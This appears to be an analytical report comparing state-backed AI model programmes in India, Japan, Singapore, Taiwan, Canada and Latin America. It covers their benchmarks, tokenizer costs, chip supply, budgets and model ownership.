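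| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Beyond AIME (hard mathematics) | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Arena Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
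| τ² (conversations that need tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Across all 15 benchmarks on the card, Sarvam 105B came first on five and last on two. GPT-OSS-120B beat it on nine of the 14 where both have scores. The result is respectable for a startup's first models of this size, but the company's statement that the model "matches or outperforms" most of its class is generous. Sarvam also compared it with some larger models from 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, which it beat on five of nine tests.

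Sarvam's reported scores contain some errors. Its blog post gives the Qwen model 34.46 on SWE-bench, but the model card gives 60.9, which would put Sarvam 105B last instead of third. The post also gives two scores for Sarvam 30B on a mathematics test, 88.3 in the text and 80.0 in the table. These look like copying errors, but they are a good reason for outside testing.

To test its models in Indian languages, Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English (50 for general chat and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding) and translated them into 22 languages, each in its native script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use for messaging. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and verbosity. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

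Such large margins probably reflect a real advantage, and Sarvam published the prompts so that others can check. But the company designed the test, an AI model judged the answers, and questions translated from English may differ from what people in Tamil Nadu or Odisha ask.

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an updated version that it compares with cheap, fast models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A user on X put its average over eight benchmarks at 73.9, against 74.0 for Google's model. Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* cautions that nobody has independently audited these figures and that the results come from internal testing, according to the model card.

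### Why a Hindi sentence can cost more

Developers charge by the token, and the same sentence can take many more tokens in Hindi than in English. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from the character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "farmer" is likely to get its own token, while its Hindi equivalent, किसान, breaks into pieces. Computers normally store each Devanagari character as three bytes, so this five-character word takes 15 bytes and, in the worst case, 15 tokens.

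Engineers call the average number of tokens per word a tokenizer's fertility. The cost of a text is then

$$\text{cost} = \text{words} \times \text{fertility} \times \text{price per token}$$

Take the sentence किसान को आज की बारिश की जानकारी चाहिए ("The farmer needs information about today's rain"), which has eight words. Suppose that one tokenizer averages 1.5 tokens per word in Hindi and another 3.75. Both values are invented, but the ratio between them, 2.5, is the best case that one Indian builder reports for its own method against OpenAI's tokenizer. Sarvam charges Rs 25 per million output tokens for its November model. At that price the first tokenizer makes the sentence 12 tokens long and the second makes it 30:

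$$12 \times \frac{25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \text{Rs } 0.0003 \qquad 30 \times \frac{25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \text{Rs } 0.00075$$

A million such answers would cost Rs 300 with the first tokenizer and Rs 750 with the second. A competitor that charged half as much per token but used the second tokenizer would still be 25% more expensive. Answers also take longer with the second tokenizer, because a model produces them one token at a time. A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 85,000 Hindi words with the first tokenizer but only 34,000 with the second.

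This is why Indian builders put so much work into tokenizers. Sarvam's covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, in 12 scripts, and the company says it has lower fertility than other open tokenizers, especially for smaller languages such as Santali and Manipuri. The 2.5-fold figure comes from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, which launched its Chariot-1 models in November 2026. Its IndicShift method maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so a model can recognise similar words in languages with different scripts, such as Hindi and Bengali. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a 5–8% gain in Indian-language performance for the same computing power, which is also the developer's own figure.

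Low token prices matter especially for public services, since a helpline for farmers could handle millions of conversations. The post on X that compared Sarvam's new model with Google's overstated the price gap. It converted Sarvam's price of Rs 25 into $0.15 and concluded that Google's model, at $0.85, cost more than five times as much. At the exchange rate implied by the mission's own budget, Rs 25 is nearly $0.29, so Google's model costs about three times as much.

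### BharatGen and the others

BharatGen is a non-profit consortium of about nine academic institutions, led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. The government's science department gave it Rs 235 crore before the mission's much larger grant. Its first language model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters. In February 2026 it launched Param-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers the same 22 languages. It has also built models for speech and reading documents. Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages* lists early uses in Maharashtra's urban development and revenue departments and in an application for doctors and patients.

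So far BharatGen has achieved much less in language models than Sarvam, with over four times the funding. The comparison is a little unfair because BharatGen's grant came five months after Sarvam's selection, it had 1,400 GPUs to Sarvam's 4,096, and it has a different job. The consultant Kashyap Kompella argues that BharatGen should concentrate on datasets, benchmarks and open research and leave products to Sarvam, which has investors to satisfy.

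Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, told Anzar and Shivam in *China's DeepSeek moment to India's sovereign AI, what BharatGen CEO said* that India needs its own models even when good ones are free to download. He argued that a country should have access to models regardless of its foreign relations, know what went into them and be able to repair them. The argument about access is weak against open weights, because nobody can take back a downloaded model, though a foreign developer can stop publishing new ones. His other two arguments are stronger, because most open-weight models come without their training data.

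Soket and ZenteiQ released their models in November 2026. Soket had promised a model with 120 billion parameters, but its EKA-1 has 26 billion and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. The company designed it for mathematics, code and reasoning, and its chief executive stresses its uses in banking and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and can run offline on a phone. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) mentions defence and government offices among the intended users.

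Chariot's suite consists of a language model and a speech generator for English and ten Indian languages. IANS counts Chariot among the first four teams selected, but the 2025 list had no company of that name. Chariot is presumably Gan or Gnani under a new name, since both had promised speech models.

### Are chips the bottleneck?

The government has spent little of the money it set aside for the mission. It spent Rs 19 crore in the first year, cut the second year's budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and allocated Rs 1,000 crore for the third. Together, these amounts are less than a fifth of the five-year total. Critics more often complain that India spends too little to compete, since American technology companies each spend more on data centres in a few weeks than the mission will in five years.

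*India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*, an opinion article in the Indian Express, argues that a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Sarvam trails the best models. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, using half as many chips as Sarvam had for under two months. Sarvam was allotted more than six times as many GPU-hours. The comparison favours DeepSeek because its figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, while Sarvam had to learn the whole process and train two models. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that experience and data were scarcer than chips.

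The article recommends that India use the best free models from abroad and spend its own money on what nobody else will build. This includes expert-written tasks in Indian law, medicine and farming, with marking schemes, that can be used to train and test models.

The research firm Rhodium Group found in *Hyperscaler Heaven?* in October 2026 that domestic computing capacity was severely underused despite the subsidy. Financial Express quotes its estimate that nearly 80% of the GPUs sit idle. Rhodium says this is because few Indian startups train models and most companies run their AI on global clouds. The same month, Business Standard reported that the mission's suppliers would probably offer capacity to foreign firms.

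Reports of idle chips would surprise many Indian founders. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) describes engineering teams that wait three or four months for GPUs. The two accounts could both be right if the idle chips are the wrong type, or if companies want their own hardware that they can rely on for years. The mission's problem would then be matching chips to users, which tripling the pool would do little to solve.

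### Foreign suppliers

The pool runs on imported hardware, and ZenteiQ trained its Dhīr models on Google's own chips in its cloud. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, acknowledged this reliance in parliament in August and said the government was reducing it through its semiconductor program and the Delhi system. The Delhi system will not help much if its chips are foreign too, and domestic chip factories are a project for the next decade. Meanwhile, the United States could slow India's model builders by restricting chip exports.

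Critics also object to Token Factory, which Sarvam launched in November to run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They say the service strays from the aim of building Indian models. Kumar replies that Sarvam bought the service's GPUs privately and that customers want their data to stay in India. He adds that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. This is a reasonable defence of the business, but it shows that Indian models cannot yet provide everything Indian customers want.

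### The trillion-parameter plans

In July 2026 Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as its current flagship, to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and science. Kumar now puts the cost at $150–200 million (Mint, *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*), five to seven times the total chip bill for its first models. Sarvam had raised $234 million by June from the Indian IT company HCLTech and several global investment firms, so private money would have to fund most of the project unless the state greatly increases its support.

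Kumar said in October that the model should be out in February 2027. He also said that Sarvam was still setting up the GPU cluster and that training would take three to four months once the cluster was ready, which leaves almost no time for delays. BharatGen also wants to build a trillion-parameter model, but plans to build one with 70–100 billion parameters first.

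## Japan's grants and its industry-owned model company

Japan also began by funding many builders. In 2026 it committed 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for a single year to a project led by one company, Noetra, in which 44 Japanese companies and organisations have invested. That is about twice India's five-year budget for its whole mission. Noetra is meant to build models for robots and factories, and the smaller awards continue.

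### GENIAC's small awards

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, have run GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, since February 2024. The programme subsidises developers' computing, helps them use data and encourages them to share what they learn. In May 2026 METI chose nine projects to make industrial data usable for AI and two to build models for robots (*Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026). In June it chose 16 projects for the fourth round of computing support (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026).

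Many of the recipients build for one industry or task. GENIAC's (2026) report on a May 2025 event, where 18 developers met possible customers, describes several of these recipients. The IT consultancy Future was training a Japanese model for software work, including work on old COBOL systems. DATAGRID was building image-editing models for online shops and manufacturers, and a deepfake detector. ABEJA adapts open-source models for individual companies and said that one of its systems had cut the work of finding corroded factory pipes by three quarters. Washinmura's *ONESTRUCTION Selected for GENIAC Phase 4 to Develop Construction-Specific AI Model* (2026) reports that ONESTRUCTION won support in the fourth round for a model that turns construction drawings into 3D data.

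The results by then were modest. Future said its model beat Meta's Llama on some tasks. But a manager at the systems integrator ITOCHU Techno-Solutions found relatively few models that his clients could use immediately, and a consultant at Nomura Research Institute wanted standard tests that compared domestic models with foreign ones such as GPT-4. An investor at SBI also blamed the buyers, saying that Japanese companies take a long time to decide, which slows startups' growth. These assessments predate the third and fourth rounds, so they may be too harsh on GENIAC now.

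NEDO has since conceded in *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, its plan for the project that Noetra won, that Japan's specialised models still rest on foreign foundation models. It worries that a foreign developer's business strategy, or the energy situation in that developer's home country, could determine how efficiently Japanese AI runs. GENIAC had funded specialised models that depended on these foreign foundation models. METI now wants Noetra to supply the foundation model while GENIAC continues to support specialised models built on it.

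### University and company models

Some Japanese developers train language models from scratch. Most of them offer several sizes, so this table lists one version of each main model.

| Model | Builder | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | LLM-jp, a research community led by the National Institute of Informatics | 172 billion |
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI and chip company | 100 billion |
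| tsuzumi 2 | NTT, the telecommunications group | 30 billion |
| Takane 32B | Fujitsu, with Canada's Cohere | 32 billion |
| Sarashina2 | SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary | 70 billion |
| Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B | Fujitsu | 35 billion total, about 3 billion active |

Researchers at LLM-jp, the academic project, trained their largest model from scratch, partly on computing that GENIAC paid for. They publish their work so others can study how such models behave.

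The companies mostly sell to Japanese businesses. Preferred Networks began selling PLaMo 3.0 Prime on 22 June 2026. The model can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and its developers drew on joint research with NICT, a national communications laboratory, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). Asia Times reports that the model costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and others. In October, SB Intuitions opened a free trial of six newer Sarashina models, including a general text model and smaller ones for search, translation and checking whether user input is safe (Mynavi News' *SB Intuitions、「Sarashinaサービス」無償ベータ版を公開* (2026)).

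Fujitsu developed Takane with a foreign partner, but it says it trained its newest model, Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B, from scratch. It announced the model on 4 December and says it beat Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B on 21 of 26 benchmarks, averaging 56.5% against Gemma's 37.6%. HeadTopics' *富士通、国産LLM「Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B」を開発し性能向上を公表* notes that Fujitsu did not publish the individual scores. Outsiders will want to see those scores because a 19-point lead over a model of similar size is large.

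Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, is also moving from adapting foreign open models to training its own. Rakuten also reportedly adapted a foreign model, from China's DeepSeek. In October Sakana announced that it would train a model provisionally named Sawara. According to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*, pre-training of a small version was to begin in December, and the company hopes to publish the weights in spring 2027. A later version could have several hundred billion parameters. Sakana argues that most computing goes into experiments, not the final training run, so a small team that experiments efficiently can compete. DeepSeek's success gives that argument some support, but Sakana has not yet shown that it can do the same.

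### The government as a customer

Japan's Digital Agency is trying to create demand for these models. It runs an AI service for civil servants, Government AI GENAI, with a pilot for 180,000 employees. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* set out plans to test models from five Japanese companies during the fiscal year. Three of the models (tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime) would run on the cloud service of Sakura Internet, the only domestic provider the government has approved for its own cloud.

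The agency scheduled several rounds of testing for September to November 2026. In each comparison, a civil servant would see answers from different models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each, and pick the better one. Some answers would come from models already in the service. The agency said it would use the results, along with reliability and cost, to decide how to buy models starting in the next fiscal year.

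Blind testing avoids one of the problems with South Korea's user panels, but people can still prefer a fluent answer that is wrong, which is a problem in a ministry. The trial also uses an old version of PLaMo, since Preferred Networks had started selling its successor before the tests began. The agency hopes that government purchasing will give developers steady demand, but it has not promised to buy anything, and the trial itself creates little revenue.

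Sakura, Preferred Networks and NICT are working on a more demanding test. NICT's software automatically writes awkward prompts, then checks a model's answers for abuse, falsehoods and conflicts with Japanese law or culture. It can also generate training data to fix the faults it finds. Because the prompts keep changing, developers would find it harder to train their models to pass the test. Sakura aims to start running the system in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027.

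### How Noetra won the contract

NEDO called for proposals for a much larger project in March 2026. Applicants had to bid for the whole project, which covered a basic reasoning model, its extension to images, video and sound, work on the physical world, and a research track that could include foreign institutions. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) also asked for people with experience training models from scratch on large numbers of GPUs. Few groups in Japan other than a national consortium could have met those conditions.

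On 30 June METI announced the winners as Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public laboratory that leads the research track. SoftBank led Noetra's creation earlier in 2026, according to TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026). Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank, where he worked on language models.

Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members. The joint release, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, gives a total of 44 investors and names 42. They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, steel companies, banks, insurers, and several developers with their own models, among them Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Sakana. Neither NTT nor Toyota is named. Some investors may want little more than to follow developments in the field. Fanuc says the investment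 will deepen its understanding of those developments, which is not a commitment to share its data.

Noetra also borrows its engineers. Preferred Networks has lent it some of the people who build PLaMo, including the head of that work, and Preferred Networks' chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, leads Noetra's model development (Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026)). Other engineers come from the core members and AIST. This gets a new company started quickly, but it takes scarce people away from the firms that already know how to train models. Preferred Networks still plans a successor to PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which it will have to develop while some of its engineers work for Noetra.

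### Who pays and who owns the model

The five-year budget is about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion). The first year accounts for nearly 39% of it, leaving an average of about 153 billion yen a year for the other four. In its call, NEDO capped the first year's proposal slightly lower, at 383.4 billion yen.

Later funding is not guaranteed. The initial contract ends in March 2028, and outside experts review the project every year before the government decides whether to continue it. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) adds regular check-ins between reviews because the technology changes quickly.

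NEDO plans to hold the intellectual property from the development track, so Noetra's shareholders will not own the main result. Japanese contractors can normally keep the rights to research that the state commissions, and the research track follows that rule. NEDO has suspended it for the development track because it wants many companies to use the model as shared infrastructure, without any one of them gaining a monopoly.

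South Korea plans to take shares in its frontier developer, and India's government holds debentures in Sarvam. Japan has chosen instead to own the model itself, and a state agency will hold the rights before anyone else receives the weights. This should give the government more direct control than a small shareholding would. Japan could also, in principle, carry out an agreement to restrict release without persuading the company's 44 investors.

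NEDO says it commissioned the work, instead of subsidising a private project, because no Japanese company could afford the chips alone. It also argues that the market for a domestic general-purpose model depends heavily on things outside Japan's control, such as foreign export rules. A company might never recover its investment if American models stay available, but Japan would badly need a substitute if it lost access to them.

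### Chips and the road to robots

Noetra is starting with computers that Japanese providers already operate. It plans to start building its own system, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, in April 2027 and to start operating it in June 2028. According to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), the site is in Sakai, near Osaka, and the government will pay for the chips.

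Noetra's five-year budget may not cover its system. At the price per GPU that South Korea has budgeted for the same generation of chips, the system would cost about $8 billion, more than the whole budget. Noetra may be able to pay less per GPU, or Korea's estimate may include things that Japan will pay for separately. Otherwise, private investors will have to contribute a lot.

The roadmap has three stages, dated by Japanese fiscal years, which run from April to March:

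- Fiscal 2026: the first version of a reasoning model that understands Japanese well and can follow instructions
- Fiscal 2028: an "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio together
- Fiscal 2030: a model that understands space and physical properties well enough for use in real environments

The second stage has a tight schedule. If the new chips start running in June 2028, Noetra will have about ten months to use them before the fiscal year ends. It could train much of the model elsewhere first, but any delay in Sakai would leave it relying on rented machines.

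METI's cautious first performance goal is for the initial model to match the basic abilities of the open models Japanese companies already use. Asia Times also reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI. So despite its large budget, Japan, unlike South Korea, is not trying to catch up to the frontier. Noetra's early models may matter more for Japan's independence than for the severe risks that an international agreement would address.

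METI wants Noetra to provide the weights of at least one model a year to Japanese developers, and the company says it will release its models in stages. By fiscal 2030, the ministry wants 80% of the state-supported companies working on robots and automated factories to use these models. That target could be a misleading measure of the models' quality, since companies that depend on METI's money have a reason to use them even if better ones exist.

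### Why robotics

The government calls the field "physical AI", meaning AI that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a robot, vehicle or other machine. A robot that picks parts from a bin, for example, has to find each part with its cameras, choose a grip, detect slipping and correct its movement within milliseconds. Much of this computation has to run on or near the robot, because a distant data centre would respond too slowly.

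A huge general model is a poor fit for that job, but it can help build smaller ones, which is why the robotics program starts with a Japanese-language model. Developers can adapt the large model for a particular machine or use it to generate synthetic training data, such as scenes from a factory floor. NEDO's target for March 2029 includes a model that can supply this kind of data.

Japan has made a large share of the world's industrial robots since the 1980s, as the government's *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026) points out. Its workforce is also shrinking. Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, told reporters that the country should use data from fields such as manufacturing, elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The government wants Japan to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots, which it expects to reach about 60 trillion yen in 2040.

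Security is another reason to build a domestic model. Tamba warns that if a foreign model controls a production line, a change in another country's laws could stop the factory, and that confidential information could leak abroad. Like BharatGen's argument about access, these concerns have little force against open-weight models, which a factory can run on its own machines. A stronger reason is that foreign developers may never publish a model that suits Japanese factories.

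### Can a late start work?

Tamba called the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). The optimistic case is that leaders in chatbots have a smaller advantage in robot AI because they trained on the web, which contains plenty of text about factories but not much about how hard to press a part into place. Japanese manufacturers have production records, skilled workers and machines for experiments. @IT's *AIの可能性をスクリーンの外側に拡大する「フィジカルAI」が日本にもたらす機会と課題* adds that their precision motors, sensors and reputation for reliability are hard for newcomers to copy.

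But conventional industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed and stop when something is out of place, so their logs probably contain few examples of the improvisation that a new model has to learn. Developers have to collect those examples on real equipment and label them, which is slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but a robot that works in a simulator can fail in a factory where the friction or lighting is slightly different.

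The companies also have to share their data. @IT warns that Japanese firms tend to hoard data and struggle to agree on what to pool and what to keep from competitors. Noetra's shareholders compete with one another in robots, machine tools and electronics. The nine GENIAC projects on industrial data suggest that METI knows how much work remains to prepare the data.

Tesla is already turning part of its California factory over to humanoid robots, and Chinese manufacturers are producing cheap ones in large numbers. Nvidia supplies Noetra's chips but also competes with it, offering its own robot models and simulation software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared at Noetra's launch and called Japan's factory data a national treasure, but Nvidia would sell chips to Japan whether or not Noetra's models succeeded.

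Data volumes give a rough idea of the gap. One Japanese company, Atom, aims to collect 150,000 hours of usable data and build 200 humanoid robots by September 2029, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. In October 2026 the San Francisco startup Nature Will (2026) claimed in its own press release that it had already trained a robot model on more than a million hours of recordings from a human's point of view. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Atom's robots will also record force and joint positions, which may make each hour more useful for training.

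In its plan to commission a survey of physical AI, NEDO describes progress in the technology as discontinuous and extremely hard to predict. That could help a latecomer if a new method made existing leads worthless. It also makes a program that runs to March 2031 risky, particularly one that won't get most of its chips until 2028.

A late start looks most likely to work for particular jobs in Japanese factories, where Noetra's investors can supply the data, test the model and buy the result. Winning nearly a third of the world market is much less likely. The government is also supporting a separate robot model from AIRoA, an industry association, with an open-source test version due around June 2027 (the government's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*). AIRoA's model is a sensible backup because companies will be able to try it on robots long before Noetra reaches the last stage of its roadmap.

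## Programs in Southeast Asia, Taiwan, Canada and Latin America

Most other national programs outside Europe, the Gulf states and Russia are much smaller than the three above and adapt a foreign model. Of the four programs in this table, only Canada's supports a company that pre-trains its own models.

| Program | Funder | Main 2026 model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | National Research Foundation, S$70 million for a program that includes it | SEA-LION v4.5, 27 billion parameters (20 May) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 |
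| TAIDE (Taiwan) | National Science and Technology Council | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602, 12 billion (13 February) | Google's Gemma 3 |
| Support for Cohere (Canada) | Federal government, up to C$240 million for computing, then a $1.6 billion stake | Command A+, 218 billion total and 25 billion active (20 May) | From scratch |
| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | CAF, a regional development bank, and Chile's AI centre CENIA, $550,000 | LatamGPT 1.0, 70 billion (1 June) | Meta's Llama 3.1 |

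### Singapore and its changing suppliers

The S$70 million (about $52 million) comes from a program that Singapore launched in 2023, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. The program also covers MERaLiON, a second family of models.

AI Singapore has built SEA-LION on foreign models since the second version. It lists models based on Google's Gemma 3 and on Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, in the same version as the Qwen-based model of November 2025. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) therefore overstates slightly in describing the Qwen-based model as a change of supplier. AI Singapore seems to choose whichever base suits a given size, so no single supplier could shut the project down.

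The local contribution is small in volume. Alibaba had trained the base model for the November release on 36 trillion tokens. The adaptation added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of that amount.

Version 4.5 involved even less training of that kind. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the developers used only distillation and model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models. They trained the model to match the probabilities that a larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the larger model's finished text. AI Singapore supplied the training examples, in English and seven regional languages. It kept Alibaba's tokenizer, so it doesn't get the savings that Indian builders get from designing their own. AI Singapore also warns in the model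 card that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

In February 2026 an opposition MP asked whether the program had met its goals and how the government measured progress. The ministry replied in writing, without giving figures, that engineers in Singapore had learned to build and fine-tune models, and that the country's central bank and Indonesia's GoTo Group had used them in applications (MDDI, 2026).

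Indonesia also has a model family, Sahabat-AI, which Chatham House describes as a public–private partnership involving Nvidia. The models are open and support local languages. Indonesia wants to avoid foreign dependence, but its program, like Singapore's, works closely with foreign companies.

### Taiwan's TAIDE

Taiwan's science council started TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in April 2023. The first models used Llama 2, and the developers moved to Llama 3 within weeks of releasing those models, according to PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times*. In August 2025 they switched to Gemma 3, so Taiwan has also changed suppliers, though both are American.

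The February 2026 version added mid-training, a further round of training on selected data before the final tuning. TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* says the Taiwanese data improved the model's knowledge of local history and geography and made its Chinese sound less like a translation. The aims are deliberately modest. Chang Chau-lyan, who directs the national supercomputing centre, told OCAC News that the project was never meant to replace ChatGPT.

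In April 2026 the council formed a task force to develop a multimodal foundation model, Chuang reported in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*. This could mean pre-training a model in Taiwan or adapting another existing model on a larger scale.

### Canada's bet on one company

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells models to businesses and governments. Its documentation for Command A+ describes the company's own pre-training and lists no other model that Command A+ depends on. The model handles 48 languages and, when compressed, can run on a single Nvidia B200. It was Cohere's first model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*.

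Command A+ is still far from the scale of the largest training runs. With 25 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 670 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 25 \times 10^{9}} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{14}$$

Training on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, would take it to about a twentieth of the threshold.

Federal support began with chips. The Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) called the award the first investment under a C$2 billion strategy for sovereign computing. It covers up to a third of a C$725 million project in which Cohere is the main tenant of a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. However, ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* shows that the American company CoreWeave builds and operates the centre, so the award helped pay a foreign company.

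To address that problem, the government invited applications in April 2026 to build a large AI supercomputer for researchers and industry, which must be Canadian-owned (Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026)). The strategy also encourages private investment in data centres and has a fund to help users pay for computing.

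In October the Canadian government, which had subsidised Cohere's chips, bought part of the company. According to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026), the deal included a promise that the company would stay Canadian. The purchase is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion.

The promise matters because Cohere is also merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reported in September that the combined company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, more than 1,000 staff and a valuation of about $20 billion. Both governments support the merger, which the companies expected to complete by the end of 2026. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cited an anonymous source who said Cohere would remain majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual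 property in Canada. Even so, the Canadian government may find it harder to make decisions about Cohere's models without consulting the German government.

### What Latam-GPT gained and lost

CENIA coordinates Latam-GPT with institutions across Latin America. Brazil contributes to the project, and Portuguese is one of the model's main languages. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) reported that the developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud.

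Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, who leads the project's pre-training team, compared the cost of adapting a model with 70 billion parameters against training one from scratch:

| | Adapt Llama | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 2 trillion |
| Operations (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Time on 128 Nvidia H200s | 6 days | 39 days |
| Cost | $360,000 | $1.2 million |

The times are too optimistic. They imply nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on each GPU, which is about the maximum Nvidia advertises. Real training runs achieve a fraction of that. The costs are more plausible, but the comparison understates what the team got from Meta. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At the same cost per operation, repeating that training would cost about $9 million, so $1.2 million would have bought a much less thoroughly trained model.

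Adapting a model to new material also moves its weights away from the values that held its old knowledge, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. During development, Florez's team saw accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fall from 73% to 63%. To limit the loss, they tried smaller adjustments at each training step and mixed scientific material back into the data.

Latam-GPT was released without benchmark results, so the researcher vgaraujov tested it against the original Llama in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. Latam-GPT scored 45.8 on a Spanish reasoning test, compared with Llama's 61.5. It also scored ten points lower than Llama on school mathematics. It scored higher, 39.5% to 37.6%, on CHOCLO, a set of questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and public figures.

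On CHOCLO it also beat two newer and smaller models, Gemma 4 (31.3%) and Qwen3.6 (27.1%). Most of its lead over Gemma came from Llama, which was already more than six points ahead without the regional data that vgaraujov credits for the result. The adaptation added only 1.9 points, and the project that built the model also wrote the questions. The gain appears at every level of difficulty, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the loss of nearly 16 points in reasoning.

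### Three classes of state

These programs differ most in what they could do if foreign developers stopped publishing models. Some states have a developer that can pre-train a large model. Others can adapt an existing model by changing its weights with their own data. The rest can only host a finished model, running it unchanged on local machines. A state belongs in the highest class that its developers have recently reached. India, for instance, is in the pre-training class because Sarvam pre-trains its own models, though Sarvam also hosts Chinese models through its Token Factory.

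Canada is in the first class with South Korea, India and Japan. Singapore, Taiwan, and Chile and its partners are adapters, and Indonesia probably is too. None of the programs is in the hosting class, because a state that only hosts has no model of its own to fund. A state can invest in AI without moving to a higher class, as Vietnam did in its 2024 agreement with Nvidia. According to Chatham House, the agreement created a research centre for software that speeds up adoption, which does not require training a foundation model.

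Computing power alone does not separate the classes. By Florez's figures, Latam-GPT's adaptation of a large Llama model took about three times as many operations as pre-training the largest model in the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which was small. Sarvam's 105B model took about 18 times as much computing as that SEA-LION model and is a better example of what the first class requires.

Moving from hosting a model to adapting one is cheap. Latam-GPT's budget shows that half a million dollars is enough if partners supply text and a few engineers know how to continue training without ruining the model.

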